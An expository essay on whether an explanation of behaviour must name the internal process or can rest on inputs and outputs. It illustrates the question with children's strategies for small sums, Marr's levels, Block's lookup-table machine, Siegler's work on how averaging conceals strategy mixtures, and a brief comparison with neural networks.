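# Explaining behaviour by its process or by its inputs and outputs: children's addition, cognitive models and neural networks

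## Functions, processes and strategies

Cognitive science is the study of how minds acquire, store and use information. It grew out of psychology, linguistics and the new field of computing in the 1950s, and many of its founders treated thinking as a form of computation. This view does not settle what it takes to explain a piece of behaviour. When a child answers that three and six make nine, the steps between the question and the answer are harder to observe than the question and answer themselves. Another person, or a machine, might reach the same answer by different steps. Many cognitive scientists hold that explaining the child's answer requires stating the steps that produced it. Others think an accurate account of which inputs lead to which outputs is enough.

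The case worked out in most detail is how young children add small numbers. There are few likely methods, and children often count aloud or on their fingers, which reveals some of the method they are using. Researchers now give similar sums to artificial neural networks, programs that learn arithmetic from examples without anyone writing out the steps. The problem 3+6 is enough to introduce the vocabulary for describing both children and networks.

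### Four ways to get from 3+6 to 9

A child who is new to addition can add 3 and 6 by counting everything. She puts up three fingers, then six more, and counts them all from 1 to 9. This method, called count-all, takes nine counts. Some children first count out the three and the six separately, which doubles the number of counts. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, also calls the method counting from one.

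The min strategy avoids most of that work. The child starts at the larger number and counts up by the smaller one. Siegler illustrates it with the same sum, in which the child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". This takes three counts, because 6 is only the starting point. "Min" is short for "minimum", the smaller of the two numbers.

In retrieval, the child recalls an answer, such as that 3+6 is 9, without working it out. Siegler describes this memory as a set of associations between a problem and possible answers, both right and wrong, so a child may associate 5+3 with 6, 7 and 9 as well as 8. In his account, every answer a child states, even a wrong one, strengthens its link to the problem. He calls the other methods backup strategies, which children use when they can't recall an answer they trust.

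Decomposition breaks a sum into pieces that are easier to add than the whole. Chesney, McNeil and colleagues (2014), who studied how second and third graders organise their knowledge of addition, give the example 3+4 = 3+3+1 = 6+1. The same method turns 3+6 into 3+3+3, but this only helps a child who can count in threes (3, 6, 9). Otherwise she adds the first two threes and is left with 6+3, the sum she started with. The example from Chesney and colleagues avoids this difficulty because the leftover piece is 1, which nearly everyone can add.

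| Strategy | Steps on 3+6 | Errors it invites | What happens with larger numbers, such as 23+46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-all | Count from 1 to 9: nine counts | Skipping a number or an object, or counting one twice: 8 or 10 | Counts grow with the sum: 69 |
| Min strategy | Pick out 6, then count 7, 8, 9: three counts | Treating "6" as the first count: 8 | Counts grow with the smaller number: 23 here, but still only three for 3+60 |
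| Retrieval | Recall 9 | Recalling a wrong answer linked to the same problem, such as 8 | No further steps, but every pair of numbers needs its own memory |
| Decomposition | Split 6 into 3+3, then go 3, 6, 9 | Dropping a piece or adding it twice: 6 or 12 | Steps grow with the number of digits: 20+40, 3+6, then 60+9 |

The last column matters because a method that is best for small sums can be useless for larger ones. A child can learn by heart the sums of all 81 ordered pairs of numbers from 1 to 9, but hardly anybody learns the 9,801 for numbers from 1 to 99. Someone who has watched a system solve only small sums may therefore not know which method it uses.

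The best method for a given child depends on more than the number of counts. The min strategy takes one count on 9+1 and five on 5+5, while count-all takes ten on both. Siegler notes that for young children, each count is slower and more error-prone when they count on from an arbitrary number than when they start from one. Although the min strategy takes fewer counts on both problems, kindergarteners and first graders use it considerably more often on 9+1 and count from one more often on 5+5.

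### Same answers, different steps

An input-output function pairs each input with the answer a system gives, but doesn't describe how the system reaches that answer. The function for addition pairs 3 and 6 with 9, 23 and 46 with 69, and so on for every pair of numbers. A process is the sequence of internal steps and representations that take a system from input to answer. A strategy is one of several processes that the same person or system can use for the same task. For example, a child may recall the answer to 2+2 and, a minute later, count on her fingers for 3+6.

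All four strategies have the same input-output function when carried out without mistakes. But children make mistakes, and these are part of their functions too. If a child regularly answers 8 to 3+6, her function differs from addition on that problem, and a pocket calculator that answers 9 does not match her, even at the level of answers. Adding correctly and giving the same answers as a particular child are therefore different standards for a model of that child.

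Two systems are weakly equivalent if they have the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also compute it by the same process. In the cognitive science textbook *Mind Body World*, Dawson (2013) also requires strongly equivalent systems to have the same architecture, meaning the set of basic operations from which they build the process.

"The same process" needs a stricter definition to be useful, and the philosopher Buller gives one in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two procedures with the same inputs and outputs are strongly equivalent when every intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the counterparts occur in the same order. For example, the states of a child who thinks "6, 7, 8, 9" match one for one with those of a program that stores a 6 and adds one three times. The nine states of count-all do not match the program's,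 although the answer is the same.

Buller also discusses a numerical example from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and puts out 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One procedure that fits is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

For the first five inputs one of the brackets is zero, so only the n at the end is left; for 6 the product is 120, and 120 + 6 is 126. An observer who stopped testing at 5 would have concluded that the computer repeats its input. Now suppose the computer actually ends by adding 2n − n instead of n. The answers are the same for every input, but the machine passes through different states on the way. Flanagan was willing to accept both descriptions as explanations. Buller objects that they are incompatible claims about what the machine does between input and output. He adds that there is no end to such rival descriptions, because there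 are indefinitely many ways to compute anything a machine can compute. For example, a machine could work out 3 + 6 by counting to nine, adding five and then subtracting five.

### Marr's three levels

The usual framework for these distinctions comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. He held that an information-processing system has to be understood at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps and the representations they work on. The implementation level covers the material that carries out the steps.

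Marr's own example was a cash register. Its computational level is the theory of addition, including the rule that order makes no difference. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) connects that rule with shoppers' expectation that the total does not depend on which item the cashier rings up first. Such expectations explain why the machine adds. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, describes the algorithmic level as adding the least significant digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9. The level below that consists of wires and transistors.

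In discussing Marr, Varma (2014) points out in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* that the rules of addition are the same in Roman numerals, base ten and base two. The steps, however, depend on the notation. In base ten, 3 + 6 needs no carrying. In base two, the same sum is 11 + 110 = 1001 and needs two carries. With Roman numerals, one can combine the symbols of III and VI to get VIIII, then rewrite it as IX. A description of the process therefore has to include how the system represents the numbers.

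Dawson also compares calculating machines to show that systems can match at one level of description and differ greatly at others. An electronic calculator combines binary digits in logic gates. Charles Babbage's difference engine, a nineteenth-century design, held each decimal digit on a geared column, and a turn of the crank added the odd-numbered columns to the even-numbered ones, then the even to the odd. The two machines share neither materials nor steps, but both count as calculators because they pair the same inputs with the same outputs.

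Marr (1976) first proposed four levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with a separate level for the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed. Dawson's architecture occupies much the same place as that level. The three-level version is enough for addition. An input-output function belongs to the computational level, although Marr also wanted that level to include the reason for the function, and a process belongs to the algorithmic level.

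### Times and errors are behaviour too

Both sides in this dispute study behaviour. The time a child takes, her slips and what she mutters while she works are as observable as her answer.

These observations bear on the process because different processes predict different ones. Suppose that each count takes about the same time. Under count-all, solution time then rises with the sum of the two numbers, and under the min strategy it rises with the smaller number:

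count-all: time = a + b × (sum of the two numbers)

min strategy: time = a + b × (smaller number)

Here a is the time for everything besides counting, such as reading the problem and speaking the answer, and b is the time for one count. Both 3+6 and 8+1 make nine, so a child who counts everything should take equally long over them. A child who uses the min strategy counts three times for 3+6 and once for 8+1, and should finish 8+1 sooner. Response times can therefore distinguish the two methods even when the answers are the same.

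Dawson sorts such clues into evidence about intermediate steps, evidence about which problems are relatively hard, and evidence from errors. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built early computer models of human problem solving, called them second-order effects, meaning unintended by-products of a process. Calculators also have second-order effects. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn asks why a calculator might take longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, when it adds large and small numbers equally fast. The answer has to describe the calculator's method.

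Someone who favours inputs and outputs can accommodate all this by including in the output the time each answer took and the chance of each error. A long enough table, or a compact formula, could then give the expected time and the likely mistakes for every sum up to 99+99 without mentioning counting. The two sides disagree about whether an account can stop at a description of what can be observed, however full. Pylyshyn thinks it can't: "Merely predicting behavior is not good enough for purposes of explanation."

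### Neural networks and their weights

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units connected by links, each with a number called its weight. The input sets the numbers on the first layer. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on their links, adds up the results and applies a fixed formula to the total. This repeats through to the last layer, whose numbers are the output. The units' values are called activations. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights a little at a time over many examples, so that the output comes closer to the right one. After training, a small network for addition might receive 3 and 6 as input and show its highest output activation on the unit for 9.

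A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained on text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the main training task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. After "3+6=" the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and "9" should get the highest. The largest language models have many billions of weights.

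A programmer writes the steps of an ordinary program, and a reader can find them in the code. Ku and colleagues stress that a language model has no such text to consult, because its algorithms emerge in training. Anyone who has the weights can print them all, along with every activation, and trace each multiplication that leads to the 9. In Marr's terms, that printout lies near the implementation level. It is a long list of sums and products, none of them labelled "count up by one" or "recall a stored answer". Researchers still have to find out whether the whole computation amounts to counting, recall, or something no child has ever done.

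The difficulty is older than neural networks. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, an extract from Dawson's textbook, describes how the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing against each other but nothing that looked like a perception. Leibniz took this as a reason to doubt that a machine could perceive. Dawson concludes only that someone who opens a calculator sees, at best, its basic components at work and never the whole adding procedure, though the procedure may still be there.

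Outsiders do not have the weights of many commercial models either, so they must work from behaviour, much as psychologists do with children. Errors can then provide evidence about the process. Ku and colleagues report tests in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29. They suggest that this is because the number 30 is more common in the text that people write. A child who counts one by one may well lose her place in a list that long, but she has no reason to do so much worse at 29 than at 30. The errors therefore make it unlikely that GPT-4 simply counted one by one, but they do not establish what it did instead.

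Must an explanation of behaviour identify the process that produces it, or does a good enough account of its inputs and outputs already explain it? Does the answer change for a neural network, where researchers may be able to inspect every weight and still not know its steps?

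## The case that an explanation must name the process

Allen Newell's case for process began as a complaint that psychology was making too little progress. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) listed 59 experimental phenomena that his colleagues were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind handles things one at a time or in parallel. Psychologists rarely settled these questions. One finding, about people who hear different items in each ear, had led to hundreds of papers over 18 years, and researchers were still offering new explanations of it.

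Newell put much of this down to the fact that one person can do the same task by radically different methods. Her method may change with her goals, her knowledge or a small detail in the task. To predict what she will do, he argued, a psychologist needs to know her goals, the structure of the task, and the fixed structure of her mental machinery. These narrow down the methods she could use, and the psychologist can then predict her behaviour from the method. A child adding 3+6, for example, wants the right answer and can keep only a few numbers in mind at once, which leaves her a handful of methods. An observer who doesn't know which one she is using can't predict how long she will take or what mistake she is likely to make.

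### Newell's two injunctions

Newell turned this into two rules for experimenters. They should know the method their subject is using, and they should never average over methods, because doing so gives "garbage or, even worse, spurious regularity".

Newell's classic example is the learning curve. Suppose ten children learn a sum, one on each of ten days, and each child goes straight from never knowing the answer to always knowing it. The group average rises by 10 percentage points a day, as if they had all been learning gradually. Newell also discusses David Klahr's work on judging the number of dots in a small group. In one version of the data, each extra dot added 66 milliseconds to the response time. When Klahr looked at a single subject and excluded trials with eye movements, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. Later research on children's addition had the same problem.

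An explanation must also describe the whole method. Psychologists often drew flow diagrams, with boxes for mental stages and arrows between them. Newell objected that these diagrams could not perform the tasks they described because they lacked a control structure, the rules that determine which operation comes next. A diagram for addition might have one box for counting and another for recall. Unless the theorist specifies when a child tries each one and when the child stops counting, the diagram will fit almost any result.

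Newell therefore wanted programs that carry out the whole task, because writing one forces the theorist to specify every step. For instance, William Chase and Herbert Simon had a theory of how chess masters come to recognise so many patterns on the board. Newell replied that this did not yet explain why masters play better. He thought somebody still had to write a program that linked patterns to moves and see whether it played as the theory predicted.

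A program with enough adjustable numbers can be made to match almost anything, so Newell also praised Donald Dansereau's way of limiting that freedom. Dansereau's program simulated people multiplying 17 by 638 in their heads. It needed at least six quantities, such as the time to perform an operation or to move a number in memory. Dansereau measured each one in a separate small study instead of choosing values that made the program fit the multiplication times.

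### Why a correct prediction may not be enough

A program can do the whole task and match people's response times without working the way people do. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, considers a model that outputs an answer to each problem and the time a person would take to reach it. He argues that psychologists would not accept it as a model of the process, however well both outputs fit the data.

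Such a model is easy to build for addition. A pocket calculator could be programmed with the formula for the min strategy, with one second for everything besides counting and 0.4 seconds for each count. Given 3+6, it would display "9" and "2.2 seconds". That time may be exactly right for some child, but the calculator would not have counted three times. In Pylyshyn's view, a model should account for the time by doing more work on the problems that take people longer.

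His reason is that science tries to connect regularities with the mechanisms that cause them. If nobody has any idea how a mechanism could produce a regularity, stating the regularity describes the behaviour without explaining it. On this realist view, theories about inner steps are claims about what is really there. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with bringing realism back to psychology.

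Strong equivalence would be a useless standard if any difference between two machines counted against it, so Pylyshyn proposes a test that ignores overall speed and compares how the number of steps changes with the input. A computer that can fetch a stored item by name needs about the same number of steps however many items it holds. A machine that has to move back and forth along a tape needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of items. The two machines use different processes even if both always find the right item. The test also separates count-all from the min strategy, but it allows that two children may be using the same method even if one counts twice as fast.

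Pylyshyn treats this as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. It also depends on the assumption that a person's response time goes up with the number of steps she takes. Buller argues that we can't use timing data to choose between models unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state.

### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

The philosopher Robert Cummins described the kind of explanation these psychologists wanted, known as functional analysis. It starts from something a system can do and breaks it into simpler things that the system does in an organised way, whereas many explanations in physics cite a law that connects a cause with its effect. Dawson, in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, divides it into three steps: specify what the system can do, break that down repeatedly, and explain the simplest parts by physical causes.

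For a child who uses the min strategy, the capacity to add two small numbers breaks down into picking the larger number, saying the next number in the sequence, keeping track of how many she has said, and stopping when that count reaches the smaller number. None of these steps requires her to know how to add. Saying the next number breaks down further into remembering her place in a memorised list and producing the word that comes after it. An analysis that included a step called "work out the total" would not explain her ability to add, because that step would require the same ability.

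Behaviourists, who wanted psychology to deal only with stimuli and responses, thought that explaining behaviour by a mental process always left that process unexplained. B. F. Skinner wrote in 1950 that after attributing behaviour to an inner event "we still have the task of accounting for the neural or mental event". The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that explaining intelligent acts by inner mental rules leads to an infinite regress. If counting explains a child's addition, something must explain the counting, and if that is another mental process, it needs explaining too.

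Cummins's third step answers this. The analysis stops at primitives, operations that the system performs because of how it is physically built. Dawson's example is colour vision. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the eye has three kinds of nerve fibre, each most sensitive to a different colour. He admitted that he had no anatomical evidence for them, but his theory accounted for colour mixing and colour blindness. Twentieth-century researchers found three kinds of receptor cell, each with its own light-sensitive pigment. Light changes the shape of a pigment molecule and that change starts a nerve signal, so there is no further mental step to explain.

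The reply defeats the claim that the regress can never end. Computers provide another counterexample, since a programmer can write the min strategy as code and an engineer can explain every basic operation of the machine that runs it. But the primitives of a commercial computer need not be those of a child. LibreTexts adds that researchers need separate behavioural evidence before they can call a step primitive. Pylyshyn is more cautious, holding that experiments can show that a step contains smaller steps but can't show that the analysis has gone far enough. Nobody has traced "say the next number" to nerve cells as researchers traced Helmholtz's fibres to receptors, so the explanation of how children add is unfinished by Cummins's own standard.

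### The argument in four premises

Put together, these views amount to the following argument.

1. Different processes can compute the same function.
2. Processes with the same function come apart when conditions change: when there is less time, when something breaks, when someone gives new instructions, when the system learns more, or when it gets an input nobody has tried.
3. Someone who explains a piece of behaviour should be able to say what would happen under such changes.
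4. Nobody can say this without knowing the process.

So an explanation has to include the process.

Different processes can compute the same function, as the four ways of adding 3 and 6 show. A critic could object that this claim also covers trivial differences. Buller's machine that adds five and then subtracts five also uses a different process, but few psychologists would care. Pylyshyn's test answers much of this objection. If adding and subtracting five takes the same time on every problem, it adds a constant to all the solution times and doesn't change how they grow. Count-all and the min strategy differ in a way that affects which problems are hard.

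The best way to check whether two processes give different results when conditions change is to change one condition at a time. The table does this for two children who both answer 9 to 3+6, one by counting and the other by recall. The entries follow from the two methods, assuming that each count takes half a second and that the child who recalls her answers can't fall back on counting. They are not experimental results.

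| Change | Child who counts up from 6 | Child who recalls 9 |
|---|---|---|
| She gets one second to answer | Runs out of time after two counts | Answers as before |
| She forgets which number comes after 7 | Gets stuck on 3+6, 3+5 and any other sum that takes her from 7 to 8 | Still answers from memory |
| Someone asks for the letter three places after F | Can use the same method: G, H, I | Gets no help from her memory of 3+6 |
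| She learns the number words up to 30 | Can now do 3+26 | Has to memorise that sum separately |
| She gets 3+16 for the first time | Counts 17, 18, 19 | Has no answer to recall |

Knowing the child's method isn't enough to derive all of these entries. The first also depends on how fast she counts, and the second holds only if her memory for the number sequence can fail separately from her memory for sums. What happens after damage depends on which parts of the brain or machine carry out which steps. Two calculators could run the same algorithm but fail differently because one stores its numbers on a chip and the other on gears. This helps explain why Pylyshyn and Dawson also want an account of the architecture, and it means that a list of steps doesn't provide everything claimed for it in the argument.

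Even when the architecture is taken into account, different processes may not produce different behaviour. Pylyshyn points out that a person can imitate another system step by step, and could even take the right length of time over each step. Two processes will usually produce different behaviour under some conditions, but an experimenter may not test those conditions.

Whether an explanation has to cover such changes is more contentious. Pylyshyn argues that it does, because a theory has to do more than fit the observations already made. Otherwise a theorist could add a new adjustable number for every observation, and the theory would always fit but never predict anything. This is a convincing argument against treating a list of past results as an explanation, but it doesn't show that an explanation must cover all five kinds of change.

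Pylyshyn gives a reason to doubt that an explanation must name the process. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, he notes that nobody blames physics for failing to explain why some parts of a table are dustier than others, because physics doesn't deal with those regularities. He adds that scientists can't know in advance which regularities their science will deal with. Someone who favours inputs and outputs could likewise say that psychology needn't explain solution times. The best answer is Newell's. Children change methods in the ordinary course of doing sums, without brain damage or strange instructions. A psychologist who leaves out the method will find that the answers and errors she does care about keep changing for no apparent reason.

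The remaining claim, that nobody can say what would happen without knowing the process, is false if taken literally, because one can make such predictions from formulas for times and errors that don't mention counting. But each formula would need its own data, and one couldn't tell from any of them that a child who has trouble with 3+6 because she forgets what follows 7 will have the same trouble with 3+5. Someone who knows that she counts can work this out before testing her. Knowing the process therefore makes it possible to get the predictions from much less data, and is often the only practical way to get them. That is a reason to look for the process, but it doesn't show that nothing else could count as an explanation.

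### Knowing some of the answers and knowing all of them

How much an explanation gains from naming the process also depends on how much of the input-output function an observer already knows. People who argue for process often switch between two situations that differ in this way.

Usually an observer has only a sample of a system's behaviour. Pylyshyn imagines a box that gives out electrical pulses. A double pulse almost always comes before a single one, except after two long-short pairs, when the order is reversed. An observer could easily write a program that reproduces this pattern, but the program would reveal nothing about how the box works. The box is sending English words in Morse code. A double pulse is *i*, a single pulse is *e*, and the two long-short pairs make *c*, so the pattern is the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". If the box sent French or German, the pattern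 would disappear, and the program would give wrong answers.

When we have only a sample of a system's answers, then, knowing its process can improve our predictions of the rest. Someone who sees a calculator get 81 sums right can also guess that it adds, and predict 69 for 23+46 without knowing its method. But the same guess would fail for a child who had memorised those 81 sums, and it fails for systems with faulty methods. Pylyshyn cites studies by John Seely Brown and colleagues that used detailed procedures to explain children's subtraction errors, which might have looked like random slips. For example, a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 35 for 42−17 instead of 25. Anyone who has spotted this procedure can predict that she will get 45 for 63−28.

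Suppose an observer knows the system's answer to every possible input. Knowing the process wouldn't help predict the answers, but it could still explain how fast the system solves different problems, how it breaks down, and what it will learn next. Pylyshyn asks why a calculator might be especially fast at finding the logarithm of 1. One possible reason is that it has that answer stored and works out the others. He also asks why the last digit of an answer is sometimes off by one. A complete table would contain those wrong digits, but the number of digits the calculator can store would explain why they occur and what would change if it could store more.

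Whether the whole function leaves anything out depends on how one defines it. A table of a child's answers today omits what she will answer after a month of lessons. A table of her answers and response times for every series of problems, instructions and lessons she might receive would also cover learning and speed, and would omit little apart from the effects of physical damage. Nobody could compile this larger table, even for one child, since on Siegler's account each answer she gives changes her memory for that problem. But one can still imagine having it, and ask whether the process would matter if all possible behaviour were already known.

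### Block's lookup-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block took up a version of that question in 1981. He argued against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. This idea refines the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that has this ability but, he argues, no intelligence. A huge team of programmers first lists every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for the conversations that begin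 with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the thinking took place when the programmers wrote the list.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, so an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go 10<sup>1500</sup> ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly, then nothing could have that ability without being intelligent, even in an imaginary case. A defender of the claim might add that an intelligent system must find its replies without searching through so many possibilities. Block answers that this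 concedes his point, because it sets a condition on the inner process.

Block also considers the charge that he has changed the meaning of "intelligent". Suppose Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, but it turns out that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. People would stop taking the games as evidence of his intelligence. Block thinks this shows that people already consider how behaviour is produced when they call it intelligent.

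If Block is right, correct outputs are not enough for intelligence. This differs from the claim that an explanation must include the process. Block allows intelligent systems to use different methods. He imagines Martians who behave like people but whose minds work very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out at least one kind of process but leaves many others open, whereas a strongly equivalent model of a person must use the same process as the person. In a later chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block also separates the two topics, discussing how to define intelligence before how to investigate human intelligence.

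One can therefore accept either claim and reject the other. Someone might think the lookup machine is intelligent because its replies are so good, and still want to know how it produces them, which it does by searching a list. Retrieval is also a legitimate way to add. A child who recalls that 3+6 is 9 does on a small scale what Block's machine does with conversations. To explain the child's answer, a psychologist needs to find out that the child recalled it, whether or not recalling a sum takes intelligence.

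## How children add, and what averaging concealed

In the 1960s Guy Groen, a doctoral student at Stanford University, studied how first graders add by timing their solutions. He assumed that a procedure with more steps takes longer (Groen, 1967, *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*).

He decided against asking the children how they added because he worried that a questioner might unknowingly encourage certain replies, and that a child who had to describe her method might switch to a different one. Children this young might also say nothing useful, or mislead him.

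### Five ways to count

Groen compared five procedures. In each of them the child sets a mental counter to some starting number and then adds ones to it.

| Where the counter starts | Counts for 3+6 | Counts for 6+3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (count-all) | 9 | 9 |
| The left-hand number | 6 | 3 |
| The right-hand number | 3 | 6 |
| The smaller number | 6 | 6 |
| The larger number (min strategy) | 3 | 3 |

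Suppes and Groen (1967) had already tried such models on first graders' response times in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*. The min strategy did well, but they had analysed only averages for the whole group. Groen wanted to know whether it held for individual children.

Groen tested 37 first graders at a Californian school, whose average age was six years and ten months. Their teachers had not taught them any of the five procedures. On each of five days, each child saw the same 55 sums on slides, none with an answer above 9, and answered by pressing one of ten numbered buttons. A timer recorded the response time to a hundredth of a second. Groen treated the first day as practice. For each child and each sum, he averaged the times of the correct answers from the other four days. He left out times of ten seconds or more because the child had probably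 stopped paying attention.

The min strategy gave the best fit for 20 of the 37 children, and count-all for one. For the other 16, Groen could not distinguish the fit of any of the five procedures from chance. Even among the 20, the fit was often loose. The min strategy explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in each child's times, where 100% means that every time falls exactly on the predicted line and 0% means that the line does not help predict the times. When Groen pooled the times of all 20 children, the strategy explained 57% of the variance, more than for any one child. On the pooled line, each extra count took about a third of a second.

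Some sums did not fit the line. Children answered 1+1, 2+2, 3+3 and 4+4 faster than they would have by counting, and Groen suggested that they had memorised these doubles. When he treated the doubles as needing no counts, the variance explained in the pooled times rose from 57% to 76%. About half the children also seemed to have memorised 4+5 and 5+4. With these allowances, the min strategy fitted about three quarters of the 37 children. Groen concluded that a large majority of the children were using it on some problems.

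Groen and his colleague John Parkman published the min model in 1972, and it became the standard account of how first and second graders add. According to Siegler, its central prediction, that solution time rises in a straight line with the smaller number, held for groups and for individual children, in Europe and North America, and in ordinary and special education. But psychologists came to accept a stronger claim than Groen had made in his dissertation, namely that children of this age *consistently* count up from the larger number.

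### What the children said

Siegler tested this claim in a 1987 paper, *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*. Like earlier researchers, he timed children from kindergarten to second grade as they added small numbers, but he also used the children's reports of how they had solved each problem.

When he averaged the times over all trials, solution time rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as the min model predicts and as earlier studies had found. But the children reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials. They described five approaches in all, and most children said they had used at least three.

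Siegler then sorted the solution times by the strategy the child reported on each trial. The min model explained 86% of the variance on trials where children reported the min strategy, more than it had in the earlier studies or in his own full data set. It always explained less than 40% on trials where they reported another strategy, and other predictors did better there.

This comparison also checks the children's reports. If the children had made up their accounts of how they added, sorting the trials by those accounts would have been like sorting them at random, and the min model should have fit every group about equally well. The large difference in fit shows that the reports carried real information about the method, although it doesn't prove that every report was right. Siegler concluded that "the min model is wrong" because it assumes that children always use the min strategy. They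 do use it on some trials, and when they say they are using it, their solution times match its predictions.

### A straight line from three strategies

How could an average over several strategies look so much like one of them? An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose a child solves sums in which the larger number is always 5 and the smaller number is m. She uses three strategies equally often:

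- She recalls the answer, which takes 2 seconds for every sum.
- She uses the min strategy at one second per count, which takes 2 + m seconds.
- She counts everything at half a second per count, which takes 2 + 0.5(5 + m) seconds.

| Sum | Retrieval | Min strategy | Count-all | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5+1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 5+2 | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 3.83 |
| 5+3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4.33 |
| 5+4 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.83 |

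The average is about 2.83 + 0.5m. The child uses the min strategy on a third of trials and takes a full second per count. A psychologist who had only the last column might well conclude that the child always uses this strategy, at half a second per count. The averages lie on a perfect straight line, so the min model explains 100% of their variance, and the psychologist could not detect the mistake from the fit.

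Any mixture of these three strategies would give a straight line, as long as the child uses them in the same proportions on every sum. Many different mixtures would give the same slope. For example, a child who uses the min strategy on half the trials, at one second per count, and recalls the answer on the rest would also take half a second longer on average each time m goes up by one.

A more careful experimenter would vary the larger number too, because only count-all takes longer when that number grows. In this example, raising the larger number by one adds a sixth of a second to the average, which is hard to detect because a six-year-old's times normally vary.

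In 1972, the same year Groen and Parkman published their model, Newell warned psychologists never to average over methods. Groen and Parkman recognised that an average could mix methods, at least for adults. They suggested that adults recall most sums in about the same time but occasionally count, which makes the average time rise with the smaller number. (Some researchers now think that what looks like recall on the smallest sums may be very fast counting.) Groen and Parkman did not treat the children's times in the same way.

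Averaging also concealed differences between children on problems such as 18+16−16, which a child can solve without any arithmetic if she notices that the 16s cancel. Bisanz and LeFevre (1990) gave such problems to first, second and fourth graders and to adults, along with problems in which nothing cancels. Every age group was faster on average when numbers cancelled, but when Bisanz and LeFevre looked at individuals, they found that only about 40% of the children relied on the shortcut. Others did all the adding and subtracting. A third set added the second number on their fingers and then put all of those fingers down at once, which saved them the subtraction but not the addition. Siegler and Roberto Araya describe this work in a chapter of *Advances in Child Development and Behavior*, edited by Kail (2005).

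### Choosing a strategy to suit the sum

Siegler and Araya call children's choices among strategies adaptive because children tend to use the quickest and easiest strategy that still gives them a good chance of being right. For example, four- and five-year-olds generally recall the answer to 2+1 but count everything for 4+5.

The choice between the two counting strategies is less obvious, since the min strategy takes fewer counts on both easy and hard sums. Yet young children use it much more on 9+1 than on 5+5 because, as Siegler noted, they find counting on harder than counting from one.

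That matters more for some sums than for others. On 9+1, the min strategy needs a tenth as many counts as count-all, so it is faster unless each of its counts takes at least ten times as long. On 5+5 it needs half as many, so the threshold is twice as long, and on 3+6 it needs a third as many, so the threshold is three times as long.

Accuracy works the same way. Suppose a child knows both strategies, and makes a mistake on 2% of counts when she starts from one and on 5% when she starts from any other number. On 9+1, she would finish count-all without a mistake about 82% of the time and the min strategy 95% of the time. On 5+5, she would still finish count-all without a mistake about 82% of the time, but the min strategy only 77% of the time. She would therefore do better to use the min strategy for 9+1 and count-all for 5+5.

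Adaptive choice makes averages even harder to interpret, because the mixture of strategies changes from sum to sum. It can produce the min model's straight line even when nobody uses the min strategy. Suppose another invented child either recalls the answer in 2 seconds or counts everything, which takes 2 seconds plus half a second per count. The sums 8+1, 7+2, 6+3 and 5+4 all make nine, so counting everything takes her 6.5 seconds for each. If she recalls the answer to 8+1 on 80% of trials, to 7+2 on 60%, to 6+3 on 40% and to 5+4 on 20%, her average times are 2.9, 3.8, 4.7 and 5.6 seconds. These averages are exactly 2 + 0.9m, where m is the smaller number, and they match those of a child who always counts up from the larger number and takes 0.9 seconds per count.

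Knowing the child and the sum isn't enough to predict which strategy she will use. When researchers gave children the same single-digit sum twice within a short time, about a third of them used a different strategy the second time. Learning alone doesn't explain these changes, because when one strategy was more advanced than the other, the less advanced one came second almost half the time. So even an average over one child's attempts at one sum, such as Groen used, may combine different strategies.

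Age groups also mix strategies. Children tend to move from counting everything (count-all) to counting up from the larger number (the min strategy), and then to recalling the answer. The older account treated these as successive stages, but they overlap a great deal. According to Siegler and Araya, count-all is the most common strategy among preschoolers, and most children give it up by second or third grade. The min strategy is rare before school and common in first and second grade. Recall becomes more frequent all the way to adulthood, but college students still use the min strategy or decomposition on 10% to 30% of single-digit sums.

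### Four things that can change

If a child uses several strategies, it is no longer enough to say that she has become faster or more accurate. Lemaire and Siegler (1995), who studied how children learn to multiply, separated four aspects of her performance:

1. which strategies she uses;
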